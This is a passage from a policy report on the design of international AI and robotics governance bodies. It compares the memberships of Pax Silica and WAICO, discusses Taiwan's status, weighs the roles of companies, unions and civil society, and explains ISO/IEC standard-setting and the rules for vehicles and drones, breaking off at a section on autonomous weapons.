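Pax Silica has grown in stages, though its organisers have not published a plan for expansion. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* lists Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD as guests at the launch in December 2025. The EU signed six months later. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate, looser statement on AI opportunity, according to ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute in Washington.

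Ten countries formed an inner group on 15 November by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed on which technologies and infrastructure to protect and resolved to set up working groups, with five proposed so far. Terminology differed even among these ten, and a footnote explains that for some of them "super intelligence" refers to artificial intelligence.

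The declaration does not explain why these ten came first. The Netherlands, home of the company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, signed Pax Silica but is not among the ten. The Philippines, which offered 1,620 hectares for the initiative's first industrial site, is not among them either. Staged membership works better when members outside the core group know what they must do to join it. Founders should publish those conditions at the start and say whether latecomers may reopen rules that the core group has already written.

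The United States and China, the two states whose membership would matter most for safety, are starting to cooperate outside any organisation. Their presidents agreed in September to create a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that in November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A coordinating body could ask the two governments to report on the civilian part of these talks and then invite other states to adopt the results. However, those states would be accepting terms they had not helped negotiate.

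### WAICO's members and the dispute over its purpose

WAICO's membership is open on paper. In 2025 a Chinese foreign ministry official, Ma Zhaoxu, said that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. No summary of the agreement mentions entry criteria. Twenty-nine countries signed on 16 July 2026. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed in Beijing on 31 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that the total reached 38 by November.

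No Western power has joined. SESEC's list of 37 contains no member of the EU, NATO or the OECD. India, the most populous developing country, is also missing. In November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

President Xi Jinping presents WAICO as China's answer to a call from the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. A Chinese research centre cited by SESEC estimates that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's population and territory. Ten of the first 29 signatories were African, which undercuts a remark, made at the discussion Tanner and colleagues summarised, that few African countries had taken part. WAICO also offers these governments practical help. Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies writes in *China’s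 World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (CEIAS, 2026) that China has promised training, cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. This help may matter more to ministries with small budgets than a chance to speak at meetings in Geneva.

Critics see WAICO as a way for China to gain influence. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends free expression, argues in the same collection that institutions gain influence by training officials, setting technical standards and building networks. He expects members to get used to a Chinese approach that favours state control of information over human rights, and then to promote it in more important bodies. Blablová thinks critics have focused too much on norms, and that WAICO mostly brings together work China already does with individual countries. It could still give China a reliable group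 of supporters at the UN and an opening for its AI products, which would bring Chinese standards with them.

Both readings can be true, since a government may get AI it could not otherwise afford while its officials become used to Chinese systems. Some participants in the July discussion said the launch was more about appearances than clear commitments. The signing ceremony gives this view some support, because the foreign representatives named by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs were deputy prime ministers and other senior officials, not heads of government.

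Better evidence will come from how WAICO operates. The case that its members have a real voice will be much stronger if its training covers American and European systems as well as Chinese ones, and if members other than China can put items on the agenda. A body that distributes only its host's products would fit the critics' description even with a hundred members, because open membership does little to limit the host's influence.

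### What each membership can do

The United States has about 75% of AI supercomputing power and China has about 15%, which gives a rough measure of what each design can achieve. Pax Silica includes the United States but not China, so its members hold between 75% and 85%. WAICO's members hold between 15% and 25%. All of this computing power belongs to countries with a seat in the UN Dialogue, where governments have promised the least.

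These shares are a good measure of who can train the largest systems but a much weaker one of who uses AI or is harmed by it. How much they matter therefore depends on the mandate.

| Task | If neither the United States nor China joins | If only one joins |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing programmes and rules | Works, because most of the texts are public | Works |
| Scientific assessment | Works if scientists from both countries can serve as individuals | Works, though the absent government can dismiss the findings more easily |
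| Building capacity | Weak, with little computing power to share beyond freely available models | Works, since one large supplier is enough |
| Certifying products | Works if the members' market is too valuable for foreign companies to leave | Works, usually with a larger market behind it |
| Inspecting large data centres | Covers at most about 10% of the computing power | Covers 75–85% with the United States, or 15–25% with China |
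| Limiting the most capable systems | Fails | Fails if the other country carries on |

A certification body needs members with large markets more than members with many computers. Roberts and colleagues describe the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules shape how companies behave elsewhere because they want to sell in Europe. A certification body led by the EU could therefore influence American and Chinese robot makers even if neither the US nor China joined. It could do little about a system that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

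A coalition without China would struggle most with limiting advanced AI. Its members could restrain their own developers and make chips harder for China to get, but China would still have about 15% of the computing power. In the CEIAS collection, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and other recent Chinese models already approach the best American ones at a fraction of the price. Developers inside the coalition would soon complain that the rules held back only them.

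Open membership has few drawbacks for a register, a forum or a scientific panel, and it brings in countries that have been left out. A body that shares information about security weaknesses needs a smaller circle, because one careless member can expose the rest. For limits on the most capable systems, the core group has to include both the United States and China, even if that makes meetings difficult. One organisation can include all of these groups if its founding text specifies which decisions each group makes. Founders should not restrict membership of the whole body when only one of its tasks requires it.

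### Taiwan and other territories with disputed status

Computing power also depends on chips, and Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced ones. The US State Department told Taiwan's Central News Agency that the island's advanced manufacturing plays a key role in the AI revolution, according to TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026). But China claims Taiwan as its territory, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. In Myanmar, by contrast, only the government is in dispute.

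A founding text that admits only "states" either excludes Taiwan or starts a dispute over what counts as a state. WAICO's text has this problem, and Taiwan cannot become an observer either, because observers must be states or intergovernmental organisations. Taiwan is not an intergovernmental organisation and, with China as a leading member, will not qualify as a state.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is open to states and to any "separate customs territory" with full autonomy over its external trade and the other matters that the WTO's founding agreement covers. Members can therefore admit a government that runs its own trade policy, as Taiwan's clearly does, without deciding whether it represents a state. Taiwan applied in 1990 to join the WTO's predecessor, whose members agreed to deal with China's application first. It joined the WTO with the rights of a full member in January 2002,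 a few weeks after China, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu".

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) calls its members "economies", and Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei". This arrangement came under strain when China's turn as host came in November 2026. Beijing said that Taiwan could attend under the one-China principle and APEC's existing memorandum. Taipei replied that its equal participation had nothing to do with that principle and demanded a written guarantee, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan appoints Acer founder as APEC envoy* (2026). Taiwan usually sends a business executive or former official to the leaders' summit to avoid political trouble, and this time it chose Stan Shih, founder of the computer maker Acer. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (2026) reported that he took part,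 so the arrangement survived even though China refuses to speak to Taiwan's president.

An observer seat that depends on invitations is much weaker than a permanent one. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, and then the invitations stopped. A founding text can avoid this by keeping the seat in place unless members vote to remove it.

Taiwan attends Pax Silica as a non-signatory participant, having endorsed its principles in a separate joint statement rather than signing the main text. This probably makes Taiwan's involvement easier to accept for signatories that do not recognise it. The initiative needs Taiwanese companies, but Taiwan is not among the ten governments setting up the working groups. The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn was expected to be the main tenant of the planned site in the Philippines. In late November, Taiwanese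 businesses were still waiting for Washington to sign the agreements before they invested, according to *Taiwanese firms waiting to see US commitment before betting on Pax Silica* (2026).

A coordinating body for AI and robotics could adapt the WTO's test:

> Any state may join. Any territory that makes and enforces its own rules on artificial intelligence and robotics may also join, under the name given in the annex. Admitting a territory implies no view on its legal status.

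Hong Kong and Macao have their own seats in the WTO, and China could ask for the same here, which would matter once the body started taking votes. China might also refuse to join a body that includes Taiwan, but it already sits with Taiwan in the WTO and APEC. In each case the two entered at about the same time, with Taiwan's name already settled. Founders who leave the annex until after China has joined will probably find it much harder to add Taiwan.

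## Giving companies, civil society and workers a role

Once founders have settled which states and territories can join, they have to decide what role to give everyone else. Companies build AI systems and robots and hold most of the records of how they fail. Trade unions represent people who work beside robots or whose shifts are assigned by software. Civil society groups, from human rights organisations to patients' associations, often hear about harm before any government records it. WAICO's observer rules exclude all of these groups, while the UN Dialogue admits them but leaves the negotiating to governments.

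### Five grades of participation

The table below ranks five ways to take part by how much influence each usually gives. Its examples come from the UN Dialogue and four older organisations. The Global Green Growth Institute (GGGI) is a treaty organisation in Seoul that helps developing countries combine economic growth with environmental protection. ICANN is the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names. The Global Fund pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and the International Labour Organization (ILO) is the UN agency for labour standards.

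| Grade | What the group can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Send in its views, which the body may ignore | Written submissions to the UN Dialogue |
| Observer status | Attend meetings and usually speak | Companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in GGGI's Assembly |
| Advisory committee | Give joint advice that the decision-makers may have to answer | Governments in ICANN |
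| Vote on the board | Help decide strategy, budgets and programmes | NGOs and companies in the Global Fund |
| Joint rule-making | Vote on the text of international rules | Employers and workers in the ILO |

Being a member of an international body does not always include the right to vote. The ITU has 194 member states and more than 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Only the states vote at the conference that governs it.

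Small procedural rights can matter more than formal status. An observer who receives drafts a month ahead may achieve more than a board member who gets the papers the night before. In a body that only compares programmes and convenes the organisations concerned, the right to put a problem on the agenda is probably more useful than a vote, because there is little to vote on.

### Seats in four existing organisations

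| Governing board | Votes | Governments | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO Governing Body | 56 | 28 | 14 employers and 14 workers |
| Global Fund board | 20 | 15 (eight donors and seven developing countries) | Three from civil society, one from business and one from private foundations |
| ICANN board | 16 | None | Eight chosen by a nominating committee, seven by technical and user groups, and the chief executive |
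| GGGI Council | Up to 16 | 11 | Five experts or non-state actors |

The ILO has shared power with employers and workers since 1919. On its Governing Body, the two groups together have as many votes as the governments, so they need only one government on their side when they agree, and the governments decide when they disagree. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference. Delegates vote individually, so a worker can vote against their own government. A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes and binds only the states that ratify it.

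The ILO's constitution requires each government to choose its country's employer and worker delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations. If a government sends a worker delegate but no employer delegate, the worker may speak but not vote. The conference can also reject, by a two-thirds vote, a delegate whom a government chose improperly. Arguments over which organisations were "most representative" began almost at once. The first advisory opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, concerned the Dutch workers' delegate in 1922.

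The ILO's model depends on each side having an organisation that can count its members. It works for robots in factories and warehouses, where employers' federations and unions already exist. It works less well for other uses of AI, since people refused a loan by a program, for example, have no national federation to represent them.

The Global Fund gives three of its 20 votes to civil society. One belongs to NGOs from developing countries, one to NGOs from rich countries, and one to people who live with HIV, tuberculosis or malaria or come from communities affected by them. Each vote is held by a constituency, a group that shares a seat and chooses who fills it. Governments hold 15 votes and could easily outvote the other five, but a decision needs enough support in each of two blocs, which gives small constituencies more weight. An AI body could copy the seat for affected people, but it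 would have to define them much more narrowly than "people affected by AI", which by now describes nearly everyone. Workers injured by robots, or people misidentified by face recognition, would be a workable group.

ICANN reverses the usual arrangement. Its bylaws bar government officials from voting seats on the board, and governments instead give advice through their own committee. The board can reject the committee's consensus advice only with at least 60% of its votes, or ten of the 16 directors, and it must then give its reasons and look for a solution both sides can accept. In 2013 the committee advised against Amazon's application for the domain ".amazon", to which Brazil and Peru had objected, and the board refused the application. An independent review panel sided with Amazon in 2017, and the board let the application proceed two years later.

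Companies accept ICANN's decisions partly because the internet needs a shared list of domain names to work. AI companies can sell their products without such a list, but this could change if AI agents from different companies need a common way to identify one another. Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026) describes a Geneva workshop where participants asked whether a body like ICANN could exist for AI protocols. Such a body makes more sense for that narrow job than for AI safety as a whole.

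The Global Green Growth Institute (GGGI) is the nearest precedent for a treaty organisation whose board includes outsiders. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Global Green Growth Institute*, which opened for signature in 2012, provides for a Council of no more than 17 members. They are five large financial contributors, five other member states, five experts or non-state actors, the host country and the director-general, who has no vote. If all 16 voters attend and the five outsiders oppose a proposal, it needs the support of nine of the 11 states. The outsiders cannot pass a proposal alone, because it also needs majorities among both the contributors and the other member states.

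The agreement also lets companies and NGOs speak as observers in the Assembly, and it sets up an advisory committee of experts and non-state actors that normally meets once a year. Founders can therefore offer several levels of participation in the same treaty. The weakness is that the Council appoints its own five outside members, so a government majority that dislikes criticism can choose people who are unlikely to criticize it.

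### What the 2026 proposals offer

The AI for Good Global Commission has two co-chairs, a president and a chief executive, but companies have far more seats than governments. ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists 44 founding members:

- 27 executives of companies, including investment firms;
- eight members of national governments, three of them presidents;
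- six officials of international bodies;
- the head of the mobile operators' trade association;
- two people from non-profit organisations.

One of those non-profits, The B Team, is itself a group of business leaders. The list includes the chief executive of Adecco, a staffing company, but no trade unionist.

The Commission cannot make rules, so this imbalance matters less than it would on a regulator's board. AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us* describes its work as convening, examining and issuing calls to action. But one of its subjects is the "appropriate level and sources of intervention" needed for responsible AI, so executives are helping to decide how much intervention in their own businesses to recommend. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) expected the group to struggle to agree on concrete goals and thought it might do best at bringing AI to people without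 internet access. That would also bring the companies new customers. More commissioners are due to join, so the ITU could still add unions and consumer groups.

At the G7 lunch in June 2026, Sam Altman proposed a standing forum to set standards for advanced models. An OpenAI official told reporters that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had compared it to the Financial Stability Board, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Carney once chaired that board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks, regulators and international bodies. Banks have no seats, so a forum that applied the same membership rules to AI would exclude companies such as OpenAI.

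Altman gave more detail two weeks later in the *Financial Times*. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he wanted government representatives, independent technical experts and others to take part. The forum would act as a check on the AI companies and give countries and companies that follow its rules access to the technology. "Others" could mean the companies themselves or unions, or it may not refer to any specific group.

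Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, answered the executives in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). He advised the G7 to accept their offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. He also wanted standards for how companies behave, such as whether they give smaller developers access to computing power. He warned that if the work covered only technical questions, the companies would get the uniform rules they want, while governments would only appear to be acting.

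Wheeler's precedents support enforcement better than mixed membership. He cites the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee, and national regulators enforce the Basel Committee's capital rules for banks. But governments, central banks and regulators run both bodies, and civil society has no vote. The ILO is a better precedent for the membership he wants, though its conventions bind only countries that choose to ratify them. A body with both mixed membership and strong enforcement would be fairly new, and governments may resist giving outsiders a vote on rules that carry penalties.

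### How membership affects the agenda

In submissions to the UN Dialogue, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that different participants would choose different agendas. Although the UN received 1,532 separate submissions, they are much weaker evidence than a poll of the world would be, because people and organisations decided for themselves whether to write.

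The consultation form completed by the Global South Alliance of civil society groups (GSA, 2026) asked respondents to select up to four of the seven official themes. A theme's rank therefore probably reflects how many respondents selected it, and is a poor measure of how strongly they felt. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that civil society sent the largest share of the submissions and that more than half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa. The large number of NGOs cannot by itself explain the gap between governments and everyone else, because the organisers compared the groups separately. But the governments that replied may have been mainly those that want help with skills and computing power, and a different set might have ranked safety first.

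Submissions of this kind can reveal problems the organisers had missed and show what organised groups care about, but not what most companies or citizens think. For example, more than 500 contained requests for the process to continue, but people who think the Dialogue is a waste of time are unlikely to have filled in the form.

They also do not show that a seat changes the result. The organisers included both capacity-building and safety among the four themes discussed in Geneva. Aneja and Gupta objected that the programme put opportunities and access ahead of safety and human rights. That order is closer to the governments' ranking than to that of most other groups. It may reflect who had the final say, or it may be arbitrary.

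Two meetings in Geneva on 8 July 2026 offer a second comparison. The AI for Good Commission, where 27 of the 44 founding members come from companies, called for action on trust, fair access and practical uses of AI (ITU, 2026). Civil society groups, academics and UN staff organised the other event, whose 180 participants included 70 from civil society, 19 from governments and 17 from industry (Global Network Initiative, *Governing AI Together*, 2026). They pressed for bans on some uses of AI, a duty on developers to keep their systems controllable, and ways to hold companies liable. Membership probably explains part of the difference, but nobody can say how much, because the organisers of each event also chose the topics in advance.

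Attendance figures are an even weaker measure of influence. The UN counts more than 3,000 participants at the first Dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government, though a co-chair put the total at 2,200 the day after it closed. Each of the four thematic discussions had one co-chair from a government and one from outside, which gave non-government participants a real role in running the meeting. But several civil society groups at the Geneva workshop said they had been given no chance to engage, and some called the consultations "more monologue than dialogue". Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), written by five coalitions, found few opportunities for direct exchange with governments.

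### Should companies have a vote?

Companies have information that a coordinating body needs. A warehouse operator can count how often its robots have stopped just short of a person, and an AI developer sees attempts at misuse that never reach the press. This is a strong reason to include companies in the body's discussions, but it does little to justify giving them a vote, since they can provide the same information as advisers.

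A better argument for giving companies a vote is that it could improve compliance. A body that cannot fine anyone depends on cooperation, and companies that helped write a standard have less excuse for ignoring it. They can also be more cautious when their competitors have accepted the same limits. Altman similarly wrote that a forum could guard against commercial pressure to race. Some participants in the Geneva workshop said AI companies often welcome outside pressure because it helps people inside the companies justify changes.

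The danger is capture, in which a group steers the body meant to oversee it. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body that would be open to this risk. Kahn (2026) explains in *A FINRA for AI?* that the leading AI companies would fund it, while independent experts and open-source developers would have seats on its board. It would test the most capable models before release, at first only if companies volunteered them. The proposed body is based on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by the firms it regulates.

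FINRA's record is not encouraging. It gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors, but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it has some interest in finding lax supervision, but zero is still surprisingly low. A former head of enforcement at FINRA said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay its fines than to meet their obligations. Independent experts on an AI board would face a similar problem if the companies they judged could cut the board's budget.

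Capture can also happen without any bad intent. Small robot makers, unlike large companies, cannot afford a full-time delegate to every committee. "Industry" also covers firms with opposed interests. The Geneva event on 8 July included a session on Asian start-ups, which often depend on the largest technology companies for models, data and computing power. A start-up might want rules that force those companies to give it access, but an industry representative from one of those companies would be unlikely to propose such rules.

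Companies should have strong advisory rights but no vote in a body that shares information and brings parties together. A vote makes more sense where companies help to pay for a joint programme, as in the Global Fund. They should not vote on whether a particular company has followed the rules.

### Whom do civil society and unions represent?

Governments do not speak for everyone in their countries. Aneja and Gupta point out that power is unequal within countries as well as between them, and they want a formal way for evidence from affected communities to inform the Dialogue's priorities and findings. IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* calls for permanent arrangements through which workers, civil society and affected communities can shape outcomes, partly because people left out of the discussion know about harms caused by specific companies.

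But an NGO may have a dozen employees, a foundation grant and no members, so diplomats can reasonably ask whom it represents. The five coalitions themselves said that women and Indigenous peoples were not well enough represented at the Dialogue. Egriselda López, one of its co-chairs, also named environmental groups and partly blamed language barriers. A seat for "civil society" can easily go to someone who speaks good English, has a travel budget and already knows many of the delegates.

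Whether an organisation needs to show whom it represents depends on what its seat allows it to do. An organisation that has documented wrongful arrests based on face recognition can offer useful evidence without having an electorate, so it should be able to present that evidence and get a reply. If it wants to vote on a budget or a rule, it should be able to show who chose it and who can remove it.

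Unions can usually meet that test because they have members and elections. But the UN Dialogue's main categories for outsiders are the private sector, the technical community, civil society and academia, so a union has to take part as civil society. Participants in the Geneva workshop found labour, among other topics, missing. A separate workers' seat seems clearly justified in a body that deals with robotics, because workers are often the people standing next to the machine. A seat held by unions would still leave many workers unrepresented, because more than half of the world's workers are in informal jobs and few of them belong to a union. In some countries, the government also controls the unions.

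Another proposal, a "citizens' track", would consult the public directly by supporting hundreds of community assemblies on AI around the world and connecting their conclusions to the Dialogue. This avoids relying on NGOs to say what people think, but somebody still has to recruit the participants, brief them and pay for the meetings. Assemblies should also add to permanent seats rather than replace them, because an assembly that has disbanded cannot check what the body did with its conclusions.

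### Safeguards

Keeping advice separate from decisions gives outsiders influence without letting them decide matters in which they have a stake. Companies, unions and NGOs can sit on an advisory panel that publishes its advice, including any dissent. The body's members then decide, and they should have to reply to the advice in writing within a fixed time. Founders could follow ICANN in requiring 60% of the votes to reject advice on which the whole panel agrees. The panel should still publish dissenting statements, because a panel that has to be unanimous may agree only on unimportant points.

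Each constituency should choose its own representatives. Otherwise the secretariat or the governments pick the critics they find easiest to work with. ECNL (2025), a centre for non-profit law, proposed that civil society organisations appoint some members of the UN Panel, that the private sector nominate independent experts, and that no single group dominate. When constituencies choose for themselves, though, the richest organisation in each can end up holding the seat for years. Term limits and rotation between regions reduce that risk, as does a right to challenge appointments, which the ILO provides.

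A cap on seats per company has to account for ownership ties between companies. For example, Amazon, Google and Anthropic each have a member on the AI for Good Commission, and Amazon and Google are both large investors in Anthropic. The founding text could count a company and its major shareholders together under the cap. It could also reserve at least one business seat for a small firm and another for a company that uses robots or AI but does not sell them, since buyers and sellers often disagree about who should pay for safety.

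Recusal, or leaving the room for a decision in which one has a stake, works for individual cases. An executive should not help decide whether their own company caused an accident. Recusal should also apply to an NGO when the case concerns one of its funders, and to a government that owns shares in the company. It works badly for general rules, because a rule on testing AI models affects every AI company, and giving companies seats would be pointless if they all had to leave. Conflicts of interest over general rules have to be handled through caps and by separating advice from decisions.

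Disclosure makes it possible to check the other safeguards. GGGI's agreement requires a policy on publishing the criteria for choosing observers and non-state Council members, along with the Council's discussions and decisions. An AI body should also publish its representatives' employers, funders and shareholdings. Brookings, for example, notes under Wheeler's article that Google and Meta give it money. The body should explain how it chooses contributors and what it does with their input, too, which participants in the Geneva workshop wanted to know about the Dialogue. A short public table listing each proposal, the response and the reason would answer most of these questions.

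A seat is of little use to people who cannot afford to attend. For the first Dialogue, outside donors paid for or otherwise supported participants from developing countries, and the joint secretariat chose the recipients. The donors, whose names the UN published as resolution 79/325 requires, were the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry. A permanent body should fund such places from its regular budget, because donors may lose interest after the first meeting. It should cover interpretation and preparation time as well as flights. The five coalitions also asked for help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. The next Dialogue is in New York, where funded delegates may still need an American visa, so the organisers should send invitations early and keep some speaking places for people who join online.

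## Connecting standards organisations and the bodies that cover robots, vehicles and weapons

Many of the companies and unions that might want a place in a coordinating body already help write technical standards, mainly through ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical equipment. Other international bodies make rules for cars, aircraft and weapons. All of these organisations have their own members and voting rules, which limit what a new coordinating body can ask of them.

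### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain. In each committee, a national body can be a participating member, which has a duty to vote, or an observing member, which receives the documents and may comment. The joint directives of ISO/IEC (2026) set out the steps:

1. A national body, a committee or certain partner organisations propose a project. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it within 12 weeks, and in all but the smallest committees at least five must also promise experts.
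2. A working group writes a draft. Countries nominate most of the experts, but these act in a personal capacity.
3. The committee comments on the draft, usually for eight weeks, and the group revises it until the chair judges that there is consensus.
4. Every national body, whether or not it belongs to the committee, may vote on the resulting "enquiry draft" over 12 weeks.
5. If the group then makes technical changes, the national bodies vote again, usually on a final draft for six weeks. If it makes none, ISO and IEC publish the standard.

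Consensus means that no important group keeps up a serious objection. It does not require unanimity, and a chair who has tried in good faith to resolve an objection can record it and move on.

To pass each of the later votes, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Abstentions don't count, and neither does a "no" without technical reasons. Suppose 45 participating members vote, 33 for and 12 against, and ten other countries vote, seven for and three against. The draft has the support of 73% of the participating members, but it fails because 15 of the 55 votes, or 27%, are against.

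ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached its final vote after 36 months, though they can extend it once by up to a year. If the subject is still changing, a committee can publish a Technical Specification instead of a full standard. A Technical Specification skips the enquiry vote and needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. It will often be the better choice for AI because models change every few months.

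### Who votes elsewhere

IEEE gives one direct vote to each expert in some projects and to each company, university or agency in others. At least 75% of the voting group must normally return a ballot, and 75% of the votes must be in favour. In the ITU, member companies can submit proposals and help write the text, but governments have the final say on standards that affect regulation or policy.

Companies do not vote in ISO, but they help decide how countries vote. A committee sets the American position on AI standards, and according to INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, its participants have included IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and the tractor maker John Deere. They have also included ITRI, a research institute in Taiwan, which has no national body in ISO, and the American arms of Nokia and Mitsubishi Electric, whose parent companies can take part in the Finnish and Japanese committees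 as well. The rules allow this, but it means that countries voting the same way on a draft may not have reached their positions independently.

### The AI committee and the robotics committee

The AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, belongs to both ISO and IEC. It had 49 participating and 26 observing countries in September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). Developing countries made up at least a third of its members. The committee involved more than 800 experts, had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more.

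The robotics committee, ISO/TC 299, is smaller. Its ISO page listed 33 participating and 10 observing countries in June 2026, with 34 published standards and 23 in development. Its scope excludes toys and military uses.

The two committees also differ in which outside groups they work with. ISO lists the European Trade Union Confederation, Consumers International, the European Commission, the OECD and UNESCO among the AI committee's partners. The robotics committee has four partners: IEEE, two robotics associations and a federation of engineers. Unions can still take part through national bodies, but it is odd that they have a formal link to the AI committee and not to the robotics committee, given that robots can physically injure workers.

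The AI and robotics committees can read each other's documents, but neither lists a joint working group with the other. The AI committee has joint groups on health software, finance and functional safety (making sure that a system fails safely). The robotics committee shares a group on medical robots with two IEC committees. The robotics committee also has its own group on datasets for humanoid robots, while the AI committee has a group on data in general. An outsider cannot tell from the titles whether these two groups have divided the work sensibly.

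More overlap may be coming. In November 2025 the parent committee for information technology authorised a workshop on possible standards for "intelligent uncrewed systems" (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025). The phrase could cover both robots and drones, which already have separate ISO committees.

### How a voluntary standard becomes nearly compulsory

Trade law gives international standards much of their force. Under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments have to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A government that follows such a standard is presumed not to be creating an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a government that writes its own rule instead may have to defend it. The agreement doesn't list the organisations whose standards count as international, and governments differ on this. The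 EU tends to favour ISO, IEC and the ITU, while the United States also accepts bodies such as IEEE. A coordinating body that labelled some standards "international" in its register would therefore be taking a side in a trade dispute.

Procurement rules and court cases add to this pressure. Wallach and Marchant also wanted governments to punish companies that cause harm by violating a voluntary standard. That would make the standard close to law, so it would matter much more who wrote it.

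The EU's AI Act already gives technical standards a legal role. It sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as managing risks and keeping records, and leaves much of the technical detail to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Once the European Commission lists one of their standards in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Companies may ignore the standard, but they must then show compliance another way, which will usually cost more.

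The Commission first wanted these standards by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC did not release the first one for public comment until October. The delay was one reason legislators postponed the high-risk obligations by 16 months. They had in effect let the pace of technical committees influence when part of the law would apply. Tanner and colleagues note that the Act's transparency rules still took effect on 2 August 2026. As a fallback, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if suitable standards do not arrive.

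The European work also shows why duplicate standards are sometimes reasonable. SC 42 had already published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. CEN and CENELEC still drafted a separate quality-management standard, because ISO/IEC 42001 mainly covers an organisation's own objectives and risks, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that sells worldwide may now need to follow both.

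Standards bodies can avoid duplication, however. In 2022 the AI committee set up a group to consider which European projects the two sides could develop jointly, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The 2025 business plan included a joint vote with an IEC committee and the European AI committee on a series of functional safety specifications.

### Vehicles and drones

The UN's forum for vehicle rules, known as WP.29, meets in Geneva under the UN Economic Commission for Europe, though many of its members are outside Europe. Under the 1958 agreement, one of the two main agreements it administers, countries that apply a UN regulation accept each other's approvals, so a car type approved in Germany needs no second approval in Japan. In 2020 the forum adopted such a regulation for systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help, and it has since worked on broader rules for automated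 driving.

The United States and China have not joined the 1958 agreement, but both belong to a 1998 agreement under which countries adopt global technical rules by consensus and then put them into national law. These rules do not require countries to accept each other's approvals. In the United States, for example, manufacturers certify their own cars. A coordinating body can therefore compare the technical content of vehicle rules across all the large markets, but it should not assume that one market will accept another's approval.

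The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for flights between countries, and a government that does not follow one has to report the difference. Its drone standards mainly concern large, remotely piloted aircraft that cross borders and share airspace with airliners. Small drones, such as those that inspect roofs, fall under national rules, for which ICAO offers model regulations. The duty to report differences is worth copying, because a coordinating body with no power to make countries adopt the same rule could still publish where their rules differ.

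### The November 2026 decision on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons come under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other arms. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) describes them as weapons that a person activates but that then select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, and many military drones are not autonomous in this sense because a person still decides when to fire.

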